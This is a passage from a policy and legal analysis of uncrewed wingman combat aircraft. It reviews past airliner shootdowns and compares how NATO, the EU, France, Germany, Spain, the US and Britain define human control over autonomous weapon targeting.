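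The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quotes the investigators' view that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. This case supports automation, because software that compared successive altitude readings would have detected that the aircraft was climbing.

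On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian forces were expecting American retaliation for Iran's missile attack on bases in Iraq. Binnie (2020) reports the Iranian aviation authority's finding that the crew's radar was misaligned by 107 degrees. At that error, an aircraft 10 km away appears about 16 km from its true position. The authority said the error "initiated a hazard chain", according to the German broadcaster DW. Software that relied on the same radar would have received the same false position, however well it classified aircraft.

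Iran's final report blamed the operator for identifying the airliner as hostile. According to Sunrise Radio's *Ukraine rejects report*, Iran also said the operator fired without a commander's authorization, and Ukraine dismissed the report as an attempt to hide the truth. If Iran's account is right, the operator needed approval, but the equipment let him fire without it. A wingman that physically cannot launch without valid approval would be safer in this respect than one that is only ordered not to.

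In the third case, on 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was trying to land at Grozny in southern Russia during a Ukrainian drone attack. Fragments from a Russian air defence missile damaged the aircraft, which crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian missiles had exploded near it. The defenders were trying to hit drones, so they presumably expected to kill nobody. An order to attack only uncrewed aircraft protects people only if the system can reliably tell them from crewed ones. As drones become more common, crews and software may both become too quick to classify an unidentified aircraft as a drone.

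Mistakes about airliners are rare, but each one can kill many people. Suppose a wingman attacking ground targets mistakes a car carrying four people for a military vehicle. An airliner with 176 people on board carries 44 times as many, so mistakes about such airliners would have to be 44 times rarer than mistakes about such cars to cause the same expected number of deaths.

Fighters and wingmen can fly closer to look at an aircraft, which the crews in these cases could not do, but a closer look does not always help. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter pilot followed a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, then shot it down with air-to-air missiles on orders from the ground, killing all 269 people on board. The pilot later said that the aircraft had looked civilian, but that a civilian type could have been serving a military purpose.

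HPCR's manual strictly limits when a force may attack an airliner. An airliner does not lose its protection merely by entering a no-fly zone. Even if it loses protection, for example by carrying troops, a force may attack only if it cannot divert the aircraft or otherwise control it. An appropriate level of command ought to decide, and the force must first warn the airliner if circumstances permit. An advance order to attack every aircraft inside a closed zone would break these rules.

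### Other aircraft that software could mistake

Fighters are relatively easy to distinguish from airliners, but air forces also want to destroy the enemy's tankers and radar aircraft, many of which are modified airliners. The E-7A, for example, is a modified Boeing 737. Its engines and length resemble an airliner's, so radar measurements of them are weak evidence that it is a military aircraft. A passive receiver could recognise the E-7A's radar while it is transmitting, but a tanker need not transmit anything so distinctive. Advance approval to attack "fighters" is therefore safer than approval to attack "support aircraft".

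Even the category "fighters" can include neutral and friendly aircraft. More than 20 countries have flown the F-16, and a neutral pilot patrolling near the fighting would not have a coalition's IFF codes. A friendly pilot would have the codes but could not send them if the aircraft's transponder failed.

Medical aircraft are harder still, because a medical helicopter may be the same model as one that carries troops. The red cross on its side is visible to a camera but not to ordinary radar. Over enemy-held territory, it is fully protected only if the enemy has consented beforehand, and a commander on that side would have to pass the consent on to the wingman. HPCR's rules allow medical aircraft to carry chaff and flares, so software that treats a burst of flares as proof that an aircraft is a warplane would sometimes be wrong.

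People can also leave the fight while their aircraft is still flying. Article 42 protects anyone who parachutes from an aircraft in distress, except airborne troops. Those it protects must be given a chance to surrender if they land in enemy territory, unless they are plainly engaging in a hostile act. A wingman that detects an abandoned fighter still flying may fire again, wasting a missile and possibly endangering the crew as they descend. In August 2023 a Russian pilot defected by flying a military helicopter to Ukraine by prior arrangement. A wingman's software would have identified it as an enemy helicopter crossing the front line, and only people who knew about the arrangement could have ordered the wingman to hold fire.

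### Before a war has begun

All these arguments assume that an armed conflict is under way. In peacetime, another country's fighter is not a lawful target just because it is military. After the Korean airliner disaster, governments amended the main treaty on civil aviation to state explicitly that they must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

On 24 November 2015 a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the Syrian border. Turkey said the bomber had ignored repeated warnings and spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace, while Russia denied it had crossed the border. Armed men on the ground shot the pilot dead as he parachuted down, which Article 42 is meant to prevent. Software could have identified the bomber and measured its position to within metres, but someone still had to decide whether such a short intrusion was worth risking conflict with a nuclear power. Advance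 approval for wingmen to attack any aircraft of a given type is therefore hard to defend unless a government has already decided to fight.

### Whether wingmen create time to check

Pilots in air combat are short of time partly because they are in danger. If wingmen fly ahead and draw the enemy's fire, the pilot can stay on course instead of dodging missiles, and has more time to compare sensors, look for civilians or call off the attack. Khachatryan argues in the Lieber Institute's analysis that wingmen leave pilots with fewer excuses, because attackers are judged by the information reasonably available to them, and confusion lowers the legal standard they must meet.

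Because nobody is on board the wingman, the air force could send it alongside an unidentified aircraft to take a picture. This weakens the case for letting the wingman decide by itself. HPCR's manual applies the duty to take precautions equally to uncrewed aircraft. The ICRC says a commander cannot skip a feasible precaution just because an autonomous weapon acts too fast to allow it. If another weapon would leave time for a person to intervene, the commander may have to use that one.

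What is feasible also depends on military considerations, however. A commander with four wingmen cannot risk one on every doubtful track, and waiting is more dangerous when the unidentified aircraft is approaching a crewed fighter. A pilot who supervises all four wingmen may also lose the extra time, a problem that another Lieber Institute article raises about operators in fast-moving operations. Khachatryan therefore wants air forces to demonstrate the benefit in trials with jamming, decoys and civilian traffic. If the wingmen do not help pilots verify targets better in such trials, they have not raised the standard that those pilots can meet.

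### The Red Cross's line between people and objects

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its sensors trigger the attack when they detect something that matches a general profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. By this definition, an uncrewed wingman is acting as an autonomous weapon if a person has only approved a target description in advance, but not if a person approves each target.

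In its 2021 position, the ICRC recommended a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It suggested limits for the rest, for example allowing them to attack only objects that are military by nature. The 2026 paper would require this limit. It would also restrict how long, how widely and how often such a weapon may attack, and confine it to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. People would have to be able to supervise it and switch it off wherever feasible.

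The ICRC lists fighter jets, tanks and military radars among objects that are generally military by nature. A wingman could therefore attack a piloted fighter under these rules, even though the pilot might well die, but could not attack a soldier standing beside a runway. The ICRC's main legal reason is that a soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds, and a general target profile cannot reliably detect either. A fighter is much less likely to lose its military status between approval and attack.

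Critics can reply that if it is wrong for software to choose who dies, it is still wrong when the person is in a fighter. This objection is strong on the ICRC's ethical grounds, which concern machines replacing human decisions over life and death. It is weaker on legal grounds, which concern how reliably a target profile picks out lawful targets. An air force that accepts the ethical objection could allow advance approval only for attacks on missiles and uncrewed aircraft, and require a person to approve each attack on a crewed one. Missiles and small drones are usually distinctive enough for this to work, but a large uncrewed wingman may be hard to tell from a crewed fighter at long range.

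### A fighter, a bomber, a radar and a column

The ICRC's proposed limits give different answers for four targets that are all at least partly military.

| Target | Military by nature? | Main danger to civilians | Advance approval under the ICRC's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter over a closed area of sea | Yes | An airliner strays into the area | Possible, for a short time and under supervision |
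| Bomber over a city | Yes | Wreckage and bombs fall on people | No |
| Radar beside a hospital | Yes | The explosion injures patients or cuts the power | No |
| Column of tanks and requisitioned trucks | Only the tanks | Fleeing civilians drive similar trucks | Possible for the tanks, if no civilians are present |

The fighter is the easiest case only while the area stays closed and someone is watching for aircraft that enter by mistake.

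The bomber shows that an air target can also endanger people on the ground. Without air resistance, wreckage from an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second would take about 45 seconds to fall from 10,000 metres and would land roughly 11 km further on. Air resistance would make most pieces land short of that, but a bomber hit before it reaches the city could still drop wreckage on the suburbs. According to the ICRC's casebook, planners can seldom foresee where a moving aircraft will be hit. A wingman's software could estimate where the wreckage would land and help choose when to fire.

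A person still has to weigh that harm against the reason for attacking. If the bomber is about to attack the city, shooting it down may save many more people than the wreckage kills. If it has dropped its bombs and is flying home, the wingman can probably wait until it has left the city, but the aircraft's signature is the same in both cases. A literal ban on autonomous weapons wherever civilians are present would be too broad, because it could also stop automatic systems from intercepting missiles aimed at a city. A treaty would need an exception for such systems, with the narrow target profile and human supervision that the ICRC already recommends.

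The radar remains a military objective even if the enemy deliberately placed it beside the hospital, but the enemy's wrongdoing does not release the attacker from its own duties. A person would need to know whether patients are inside the hospital, how far the explosion would reach and how urgently the radar must stop working. If the radar is guiding missiles at a crewed aircraft, the advantage of destroying it is large. If a wingman can jam it for ten minutes while the fighters pass, an attack may be unnecessary. Article 57 also requires an attacker who can choose between targets offering a similar advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least, so another radar in open country might be the better target.

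Software might reliably distinguish tanks from trucks in the column, as Brimstone's radar does, without detecting what the trucks are carrying. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to attack repurposed utility trucks could easily hit similar ones full of fleeing civilians. If a commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, activating the weapon would be an indiscriminate attack. Limiting the wingman to tanks avoids much of this danger, but the explosion would still endanger a bus driving beside a tank, so somebody has to look at the whole column before the wingman fires.

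### Wingmen that will do both

The same aircraft may soon have to deal with all four of these targets. Air combat is the main mission for the first American wingmen, but the US Air Force expects to add ground attack in later versions, FlightGlobal reports. The YFQ-44A, which fired a missile in July, has already had a fit check with air-to-ground munitions, according to TWZ. A fit check shows only whether a weapon physically fits on the aircraft, so it doesn't show whether the software can choose a lawful target for it.

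Germany plans to use its Valkyries first for ground attack, the harder case. Jennings (2026) reports in *ILA 2026* that Airbus intends the later Ravenstorm to carry precision weapons for surface targets as well as air-to-air missiles, and to jam enemy air defences.

A good record in air combat would be weak evidence that a wingman can be trusted to attack ground targets near a road or a hospital. Air forces should therefore tie permission to release a weapon to the type of target, not to the aircraft. A wingman carrying both air-to-air missiles and bombs could have advance approval to intercept cruise missiles over a closed area of sea, while its software blocked the release of a bomb until a person had approved that target.

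## What NATO, the EU, France, Germany and Spain have committed to

France, Germany and Spain belong to both NATO and the EU, and all three are parties to Additional Protocol I. The treaty requires them to verify targets and limit civilian harm in any attack, but it does not mention autonomy. Newer documents do, but most have no legal force. In them, governments, parliaments and advisers promise that people will keep control over weapons, usually without specifying whether a pilot must approve each target or may approve a description of targets in advance.

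### What "meaningful human control" asks for

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes divided it into four elements: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to act in time, and someone who is accountable. A pilot who approves an attack on a red symbol without seeing any evidence has acted in time but lacks the information.

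In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact test with two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge. If a commander would call off an attack because an airliner had appeared, the wingman must also hold fire when one appears. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for the result.

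By this test, approving each target is neither necessary nor sufficient. A commander who knows a classifier's weaknesses and approves attacks on cruise missiles over a closed area of sea could meet both conditions without approving each one. A pilot who confirms every target might still fail both, for example by confirming eight in five seconds on a display that doesn't show the classifier's uncertainty.

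For now, two governments can both promise "meaningful human control" and build very different wingmen, because nobody has built up a body of practice around the word "meaningful". Critics usually object that the word is too vague for a legal rule, but the rule of proportionality depends on the word "excessive", which is just as vague. Commanders can apply that rule because armed forces and courts have built up decades of practice around the word.

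The United States prefers the term "human judgment" to "human control". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. The difference matters for wingmen because a commander can use careful judgment at 14:00 and then have no control over the aircraft until 15:00. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the latest UN conference, kept to the stronger term and urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

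### NATO's six principles

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. A July 2024 revision kept its six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The strategy is a political commitment, so a state that ignored it would not be breaking a treaty.

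Three of the principles affect an attack directly. Under the principle of responsibility, the allies promise that they will develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The principle applies to engagement approval, but a commander who approves a category of target in advance can be as clearly responsible as a pilot who approves one aircraft.

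Reliability requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within them. This matters mostly for identification. If engineers have tested a wingman's classifier against fighters over the sea, using it near an airliner route is a different use case, so it needs its own testing. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 followed from a similar mismatch between tested and actual use.

Governability concerns what happens after approval. Allies must be able to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system behaves in unintended ways. The principle does not require a person to take these steps, so a wingman that has lost its datalink could comply if its own software detected the fault and held fire. However, the software may not detect a fault if it has mistaken an airliner for a bomber.

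NATO also set up a review board for data and AI in 2022 and asked it to develop a certification standard. Such a standard could turn the principles into tests that a wingman passes or fails. The principles leave each ally free to choose between per-target and pre-delegated approval.

### The EU's money and the Parliament's resolutions

The strictest binding rule in the EU is a condition on funding. Except for defensive countermeasures, the European Defence Fund's regulation allows funding for a lethal autonomous weapon only if people have the possibility for meaningful control "over selection and engagement decisions when carrying out strikes against humans". Unlike NATO's principles, the regulation specifies which steps it covers, which this report calls identification and approval.

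Two parts of that wording weaken the exclusion. It covers weapons that lack the *possibility* for human control. A wingman that can either ask the pilot about each target or choose targets by itself offers that possibility, so a company could argue that the fund may pay for it. The regulation does not govern which mode an air force later uses.

The other weak point is the phrase "strikes against humans", which the regulation leaves open to two readings. The narrow reading covers only weapons aimed at people, such as soldiers beside a runway. The broad reading covers any attack likely to kill someone, including a missile fired at a piloted fighter. The broad reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because the pilot is likely to die whether the missile is aimed at the person or the aircraft.

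The rule also does not apply to weapons that governments develop or buy with their own money, as they do with most combat aircraft. Germany can order Valkyries from its national budget without meeting this condition. In air combat, the fund has so far paid mainly for work such as EICACS, a Dassault-led project on common standards for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The EU's AI Act does not cover nationally funded weapons either, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

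The European Parliament has gone further than the regulation, but in non-binding resolutions. In September 2018 it voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on a treaty to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. One sentence applies directly to uncrewed wingmen: "engagement decisions against human-inhabited aircraft should be taken by human operators". Under the same paragraph, systems that defend forces against missiles, munitions and aircraft do not count as lethal autonomous weapons.

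The Parliament therefore distinguished between crewed and uncrewed targets in the air eight years ago. A wingman could shoot down a cruise missile automatically, but a person would have to decide on any attack on a piloted fighter, even in defence. A commander might argue that approving attacks on "any enemy bomber in this box" is also a decision by a human operator. That argument is harder to make under a second resolution, passed in January 2021 by a much smaller majority of 364 to 274, in which the Parliament insisted that human operators decide both to select a target and to take lethal action.

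### France's line between full and partial autonomy

In April 2019 Florence Parly, then the French defence minister, said that France refused to entrust decisions of life and death to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. She later asked the ministry's new ethics committee, whose members include officers, lawyers, doctors and philosophers, how this position should apply to weapons. The committee published its opinion in April 2021. The opinion is advice to the minister and has no legal force of its own.

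The committee distinguished two kinds of weapon and advised France to renounce one of them, the fully autonomous kind (*SALA* in its French abbreviation). Such a weapon is capable of "changing its own rules of operation" beyond the framework people have set, particularly on which targets to engage. It can also act without a human commander having assessed the situation.

A partially autonomous weapon, or *SALIA*, may use software for identification, classification, interception and engagement, provided that commanders have assessed the situation and stay responsible. The committee accepted these weapons on the condition that commanders limit the mission, including its time and area, and that the system does not give itself a new mission or change its rules without their agreement. The system's users must also be competent and have grounds for trusting it.

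This line is much higher in the chain of command than the Parliament's. It determines who writes the rules for an attack, but not who applies them to a particular aircraft. Suppose a French commander studies the situation and orders a wingman to attack any fighter in a marked area for an hour. The software decides which aircraft are targets, but it does not change the area, the time limit or the type of target. By the committee's definition, this wingman is only partially autonomous.

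Critics of such definitions object that they ban only a weapon nobody wants, since an officer has no use for an aircraft that rewrites its own orders. That is a fair objection to the ban, but the conditions on partially autonomous weapons matter more. One of them, that a weapon must not give itself a new mission, affects uncrewed wingmen. A wingman that finds its assigned valley empty and moves on to a second one by itself has arguably broken this condition.

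### The Franco-German paper, and Germany and Spain

France and Germany proposed a similar approach, with two tiers, in a joint paper for the UN talks in 2021. States would renounce lethal weapons that operate "completely outside" human control and a human chain of command, and would regulate the rest to keep people responsible and in control. Spain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden joined the two countries in July 2022 in a paper that developed the same idea.

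The 2022 paper comes closest to describing an acceptable order to a wingman. People would define the objective, the type of target, and the limits of place and time. They would have to approve any substantial change to the mission. There would be a communication link, even if only intermittent, and a way to switch the system off, unless this was technically infeasible.

These conditions cover most of what makes an advance approval safe, but they do not cap the number of weapons or require a standard of identification. The exception for technical infeasibility is also broad. It is reasonable for a missile in its last ten seconds of flight, but an air force could also invoke it for a wingman that it chose to send beyond datalink range.

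Both papers are negotiating proposals and do not bind even the governments that signed them. It would still be awkward for Germany or Spain to field a wingman that failed tests they had urged other countries to adopt.

Germany's domestic promises have become slightly looser. The 2018 coalition agreement rejected autonomous weapons removed from human control. The 2021 agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons "completely" removed from human control and promised to work for an international ban on them. A single order at the start of a mission might be enough human control to satisfy that wording. Coalition agreements are political contracts between parties, and the parties to the 2021 agreement no longer govern together. No German statute requires a pilot to approve each target.

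Spain has made its commitments mostly in international forums. At the Ibero-American summit in March 2023, Spain and the other governments called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. In February 2026, Spain hosted a summit on military AI in A Coruña, where 35 of the 85 governments present, among them France and Germany, endorsed principles that include human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. The United States and China did not endorse them. None of these texts distinguishes between approving a target and approving a description of a target.

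In December 2024, France, Germany and Spain all voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 166 votes to 3. Such resolutions are recommendations, and this one scheduled more consultations.

### The American directive

US policy matters to European air forces because the Valkyrie's airframe comes from the US company Kratos, and because European wingmen will have to fly with US ones. The relevant policy is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. The latest published version dates from January 2023.

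The directive binds people inside the Department of Defense, including those who build functions for crewed armed aircraft. It does not apply to Germany, even if Germany buys American aircraft. Foreign sales go through ordinary export and technology-security procedures.

Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not specify when during an attack a person must exercise this judgment. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The US Air Force's promise that the decision to release a weapon stays "exclusively with a human operator"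 is therefore stricter than the directive requires.

The directive sorts weapons by what they can do once a person has activated them.

| Category | What the weapon may do | Wingman example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | "Attack this track" |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Select and engage targets while a person can step in and stop it | "Attack any bomber in this box", with a working datalink |
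| Autonomous | Select and engage targets without further human action | The same order after the link has failed |

The supervised category is part of the autonomous one, so weapons in both normally need senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon can keep its attacks within the intended time and area, that engineers have a realistic plan to test it, and that lawyers have examined it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

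Breaking Defense found that the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for officials and a working group to guide them, but no major new limits on development. The review may slow a programme down, but its main effect is to give makers a reason to keep per-target approval for now. An aircraft that needs human approval for each target can stay in the semi-autonomous category and avoid two rounds of senior review.

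A network of aircraft is harder to classify. Suppose one wingman detects and labels a radar, software in the combat cloud picks a second wingman to attack it, and that aircraft fires. Together the three have selected and engaged the target, but none of them has done both alone. CSIS argues for treating a kill chain like this as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. Just Security argues that tightening the existing definitions would be enough, because people already use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. CSIS has the better case for wingmen, since clearer terms for each aircraft would still leave the network without a category.

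### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, and one banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them. Campaigners hoped for a similar protocol on autonomous weapons, but the parties decide by consensus, so any party can block it.

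In 2019 France, Germany and Spain endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One states that people must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles are not binding and do not specify which decisions a person must make.

Agreeing on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons took longer. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still wrote that international forums had no definition in common use. On 5 September the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that all 128 countries had agreed on a text that defines these weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text was not public at the time. Earlier drafts described a weapon that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person stepping in to perform those tasks. If the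 final text is similar, a wingman that attacks pre-approved types of aircraft would count as a lethal autonomous weapon, but one that asks a person to approve each target would not. Meeting the definition would not in itself make a weapon illegal, because the drafts set rules for such weapons as well as prohibitions.

The parties then met in Geneva for a review conference from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Austria, Belgium and Ireland are EU members, and Belgium is also in NATO. France, Germany and Spain were not among the proposers. Midway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

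They did not get it. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition in particular. The agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

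Accounts of the result differ more in tone than in substance. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward because states now have a mandate to begin drafting an instrument. The law professor Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces that statement beside a news report that calls the outcome minimal. Campaigners told the Associated Press that states had merely postponed the problem for two years. Both views have merit, because diplomats can now draft an instrument, but any single government can still reject the draft or insist that it be voluntary.

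If diplomats finish negotiating in 2028, that will be about a year before Germany plans to put the Valkyrie wingman into operation, and governments would still have to ratify any binding text. Designers are already making choices about cockpit displays and consent messages. States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines in 1997, but it would bind only those that joined.

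### The FCAS ethics panel

In 2019, Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE founded a panel on the responsible use of new technologies in FCAS, then a plan for a joint fighter accompanied by uncrewed aircraft. They hoped to build human control into the design. The panel's members came from industry, German ministries, universities and think tanks. The panel wanted engineers to turn legal and ethical principles into technical requirements from the start, because changing a finished combat aircraft is slow and expensive.

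A working paper listed ways FCAS might use AI, including mission planning, threat assessment, pilot training and target identification. It then applied a checklist for trustworthy AI that an expert group had written for the European Commission. The checklist covers, for instance, whether a person can oversee the system and whether its results are explainable. The exercise showed that many of the questions also apply to weapons, although the checklist was meant for civilian products and gives little guidance on when an attack is lawful.

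Fraunhofer also built a demonstrator that simulates a mission in which uncrewed aircraft look for mobile air defences. Software labels vehicles in their camera images, gives a confidence value for each label and shows which parts of the image led to it. The operator can study the image, ask for more information and reject the label, for example after seeing that the software based it on a shadow.

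The demonstrator deals mainly with identification. Its operator sits at a workstation and looks at one vehicle at a time, so we can learn little from it about a fighter pilot who has eight targets and five seconds for each. Highlighted pixels can also mislead, because a plausible explanation makes people more confident in a label whether it is right or wrong.

Critics doubt that good design can secure control. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers coordinated from Berlin, distinguished control by design from control in use and considered both necessary. Even if a cockpit shows a camera picture of every target, a commander can order pilots to approve targets in groups, or send the wingmen where the datalink will fail. The political theorist Elke Schwarz went further in 2018, arguing that people who work with fast digital systems adapt their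 reasoning to them, so human control may cease to be meaningful even when a person formally decides.

Supporters can answer that control in use depends on control by design, because a commander cannot order a pilot to look at a picture the wingman never sends. They are right, which is a good reason to build the panel's proposals into Airbus's wingmen whatever becomes of FCAS. But this does not answer the point about orders, since the panel could only advise and the customer decides how to use the aircraft. To secure control, an air force would have to adopt rules that require pilots to use what the designers provide, and give them enough time to do so.

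### The four arrangements compared

The table applies each text to four ways of using a wingman. Narrow pre-delegation means the order to attack two types of bomber in a small box for 30 minutes, and broad pre-delegation means "any fighter in this area for an hour". Automatic defence covers decoys, jamming and interceptors fired at incoming missiles, but not return fire at whoever launched them. "Barred" means the text rejects the arrangement, even where the text has no legal power to stop it.

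| Text and its force | Per-target approval | Narrow pre-delegation | Broad pre-delegation | Automatic defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles (political) | Allowed: a person is clearly responsible | Allowed, if tested for that use | Unclear: "any fighter" may not be a well-defined use | Allowed, if tested and able to shut down |
| European Defence Fund rule (binding, for its own grants only) | Allowed: a person controls selection | Unclear: the rule does not define control over selection | Unclear: an aircraft that also offers per-target approval might qualify | Allowed: the rule exempts countermeasures |
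| European Parliament resolutions (non-binding) | Allowed: a person selects the target | Barred for crewed targets: software selects the aircraft | Barred for crewed targets, for the same reason | Allowed: outside the Parliament's definition |
| French ethics committee (advice) | Allowed: commanders keep control | Allowed: commanders set the limits | Allowed, if commanders have assessed the situation and software cannot change the limits | Allowed, within limits set beforehand |
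| Franco-German paper and its 2022 successor (proposals) | Allowed: a person takes the decision | Allowed: target type, place and time are all limited | Unclear: the target type may be too loose | Allowed, within limits set beforehand |
| German coalition agreement of 2021 (political, now lapsed) | Allowed: a person decides | Allowed: not "completely" removed from human control | Unclear: one order may or may not be enough control | Allowed: people switch it on and set its limits |
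| Spain's summit declarations (political) | Allowed: a person is responsible | Unclear: no rule on advance approval | Unclear, for the same reason | Unclear: no specific rule on defence |
| US Directive 3000.09 (binding inside the department) | Allowed: semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Allowed after senior review: software selects the aircraft | Allowed after senior review, though harder to justify | Allowed: exemptions often remove the senior review |
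| UN mandate of November 2026 (no rules yet) | Allowed: nothing forbids it | Allowed, until states agree on rules | Allowed, until states agree on rules | Allowed, until states agree on rules |

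## The positions of Britain, Japan and Italy

Britain, Japan and Italy are developing the GCAP fighter together, but each decides for itself how far its forces may rely on autonomous weapons. All three promise that people will stay involved in attacks. For uncrewed wingmen, the main question is when that involvement has to happen. In the earlier example, a wingman is ordered to attack two types of bomber inside a marked box, and it might find one 20 minutes later. In its policy, Britain comes close to saying that the limits the pilot set in the order can be enough human involvement. Japan's and Italy's commitments are compatible with the same answer, but we have to infer it.

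### Britain: control through limits set in advance

The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could be real-time supervision or control "exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". A pilot who limits a wingman to two types of bomber, one area and 30 minutes has set such parameters. British policy therefore allows a pilot, in principle, to approve weapon release in advance, though the ministry wants to decide the right degree of autonomy case by case.

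The ministry argues that constant supervision can be an unnecessary constraint. It gives the example of a warship that may need to open fire faster than a person could react when hypersonic missiles are attacking it. The example supports automatic defence more than it supports letting an uncrewed wingman fire on bombers without approval, since there is usually time for a person to approve that shot.

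The same policy states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The ministry's definitions make this compatible with approval in advance. The RAF's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (2024) reproduces the ministry's 2019 scale of autonomy. A "highly autonomous" system makes its own decisions in conditions that a human operator has specified, while a "fully autonomous" one does so in all conditions and without supervision. The wingman in the bomber example is only highly autonomous, so Britain could put it into service without breaking the policy, although it would be an autonomous weapon under the American directive.

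Enemark raised a similar objection in evidence to the House of Lords. An earlier British definition covered only systems that could understand "higher-level intent", which Enemark took to mean a highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in future. Britain gives up little by promising not to build such a machine. Enemark recommended bringing the definition closer to those of the United States and the Red Cross.

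### The Lords committee and the government's reply

In December 2023 the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems recommended defining a weapon as fully autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. Under that definition, the wingman in the bomber example would have been fully autonomous, and the government would have had to give up either its promise or the wingman.

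The government refused to adopt any definition. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) gives two main reasons. One is that an official definition could become the starting point for a treaty ban, which the ministry considered a threat to British defence interests at a time of Russian aggression. That explains why a definition would be inconvenient but does not show that the committee's was wrong.

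The other, more substantial reason is that a definition based on what a system could do would also cover systems that other controls prevent from acting autonomously. One example is a wingman whose software could select targets but which cannot fire without a pilot's consent. It would be odd to put it in the same category as a wingman that needs no consent.

Enemark's evidence contains the best reply to the government's objection. Commanders can change their choices more easily than engineers can change a design, and if someone can hand target selection to the software by flicking a switch, human control is less meaningful even while the switch is off. The government's objection is sound if letting the wingman fire by itself would take new software and another round of testing, but Enemark's reply is stronger if a squadron commander can allow it before take-off.

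The committee also wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, particularly over selecting and attacking targets. The Ministry of Defence agreed that control should cover the weapon's whole life, and it counts testing, operator training, targeting procedures, the setting of parameters and even investigations after an attack as human control. This is partly right, since most of the errors behind the 2003 Tornado shootdown happened before the Patriot crew saw the track. But people design and test every weapon, so on this view almost any weapon has had some human involvement, even if nobody exercises judgment about the target, which was the committee's concern.

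The reply suggests that Britain might allow more autonomy for an engagement at sea or a fast defensive air system than for operations in a complex city. A wingman over open water is therefore a better candidate for advance approval than one over suburbs.

### What British forces have to do

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, turns the policy into instructions for the ministry's staff. "Must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. For every intended use of a system, staff must set out where people exercise control and who is responsible, and they must re-examine this if the use changes. An air force that had cleared a wingman to attack fighters over the sea would have to re-examine both points before sending it against radars near a town.

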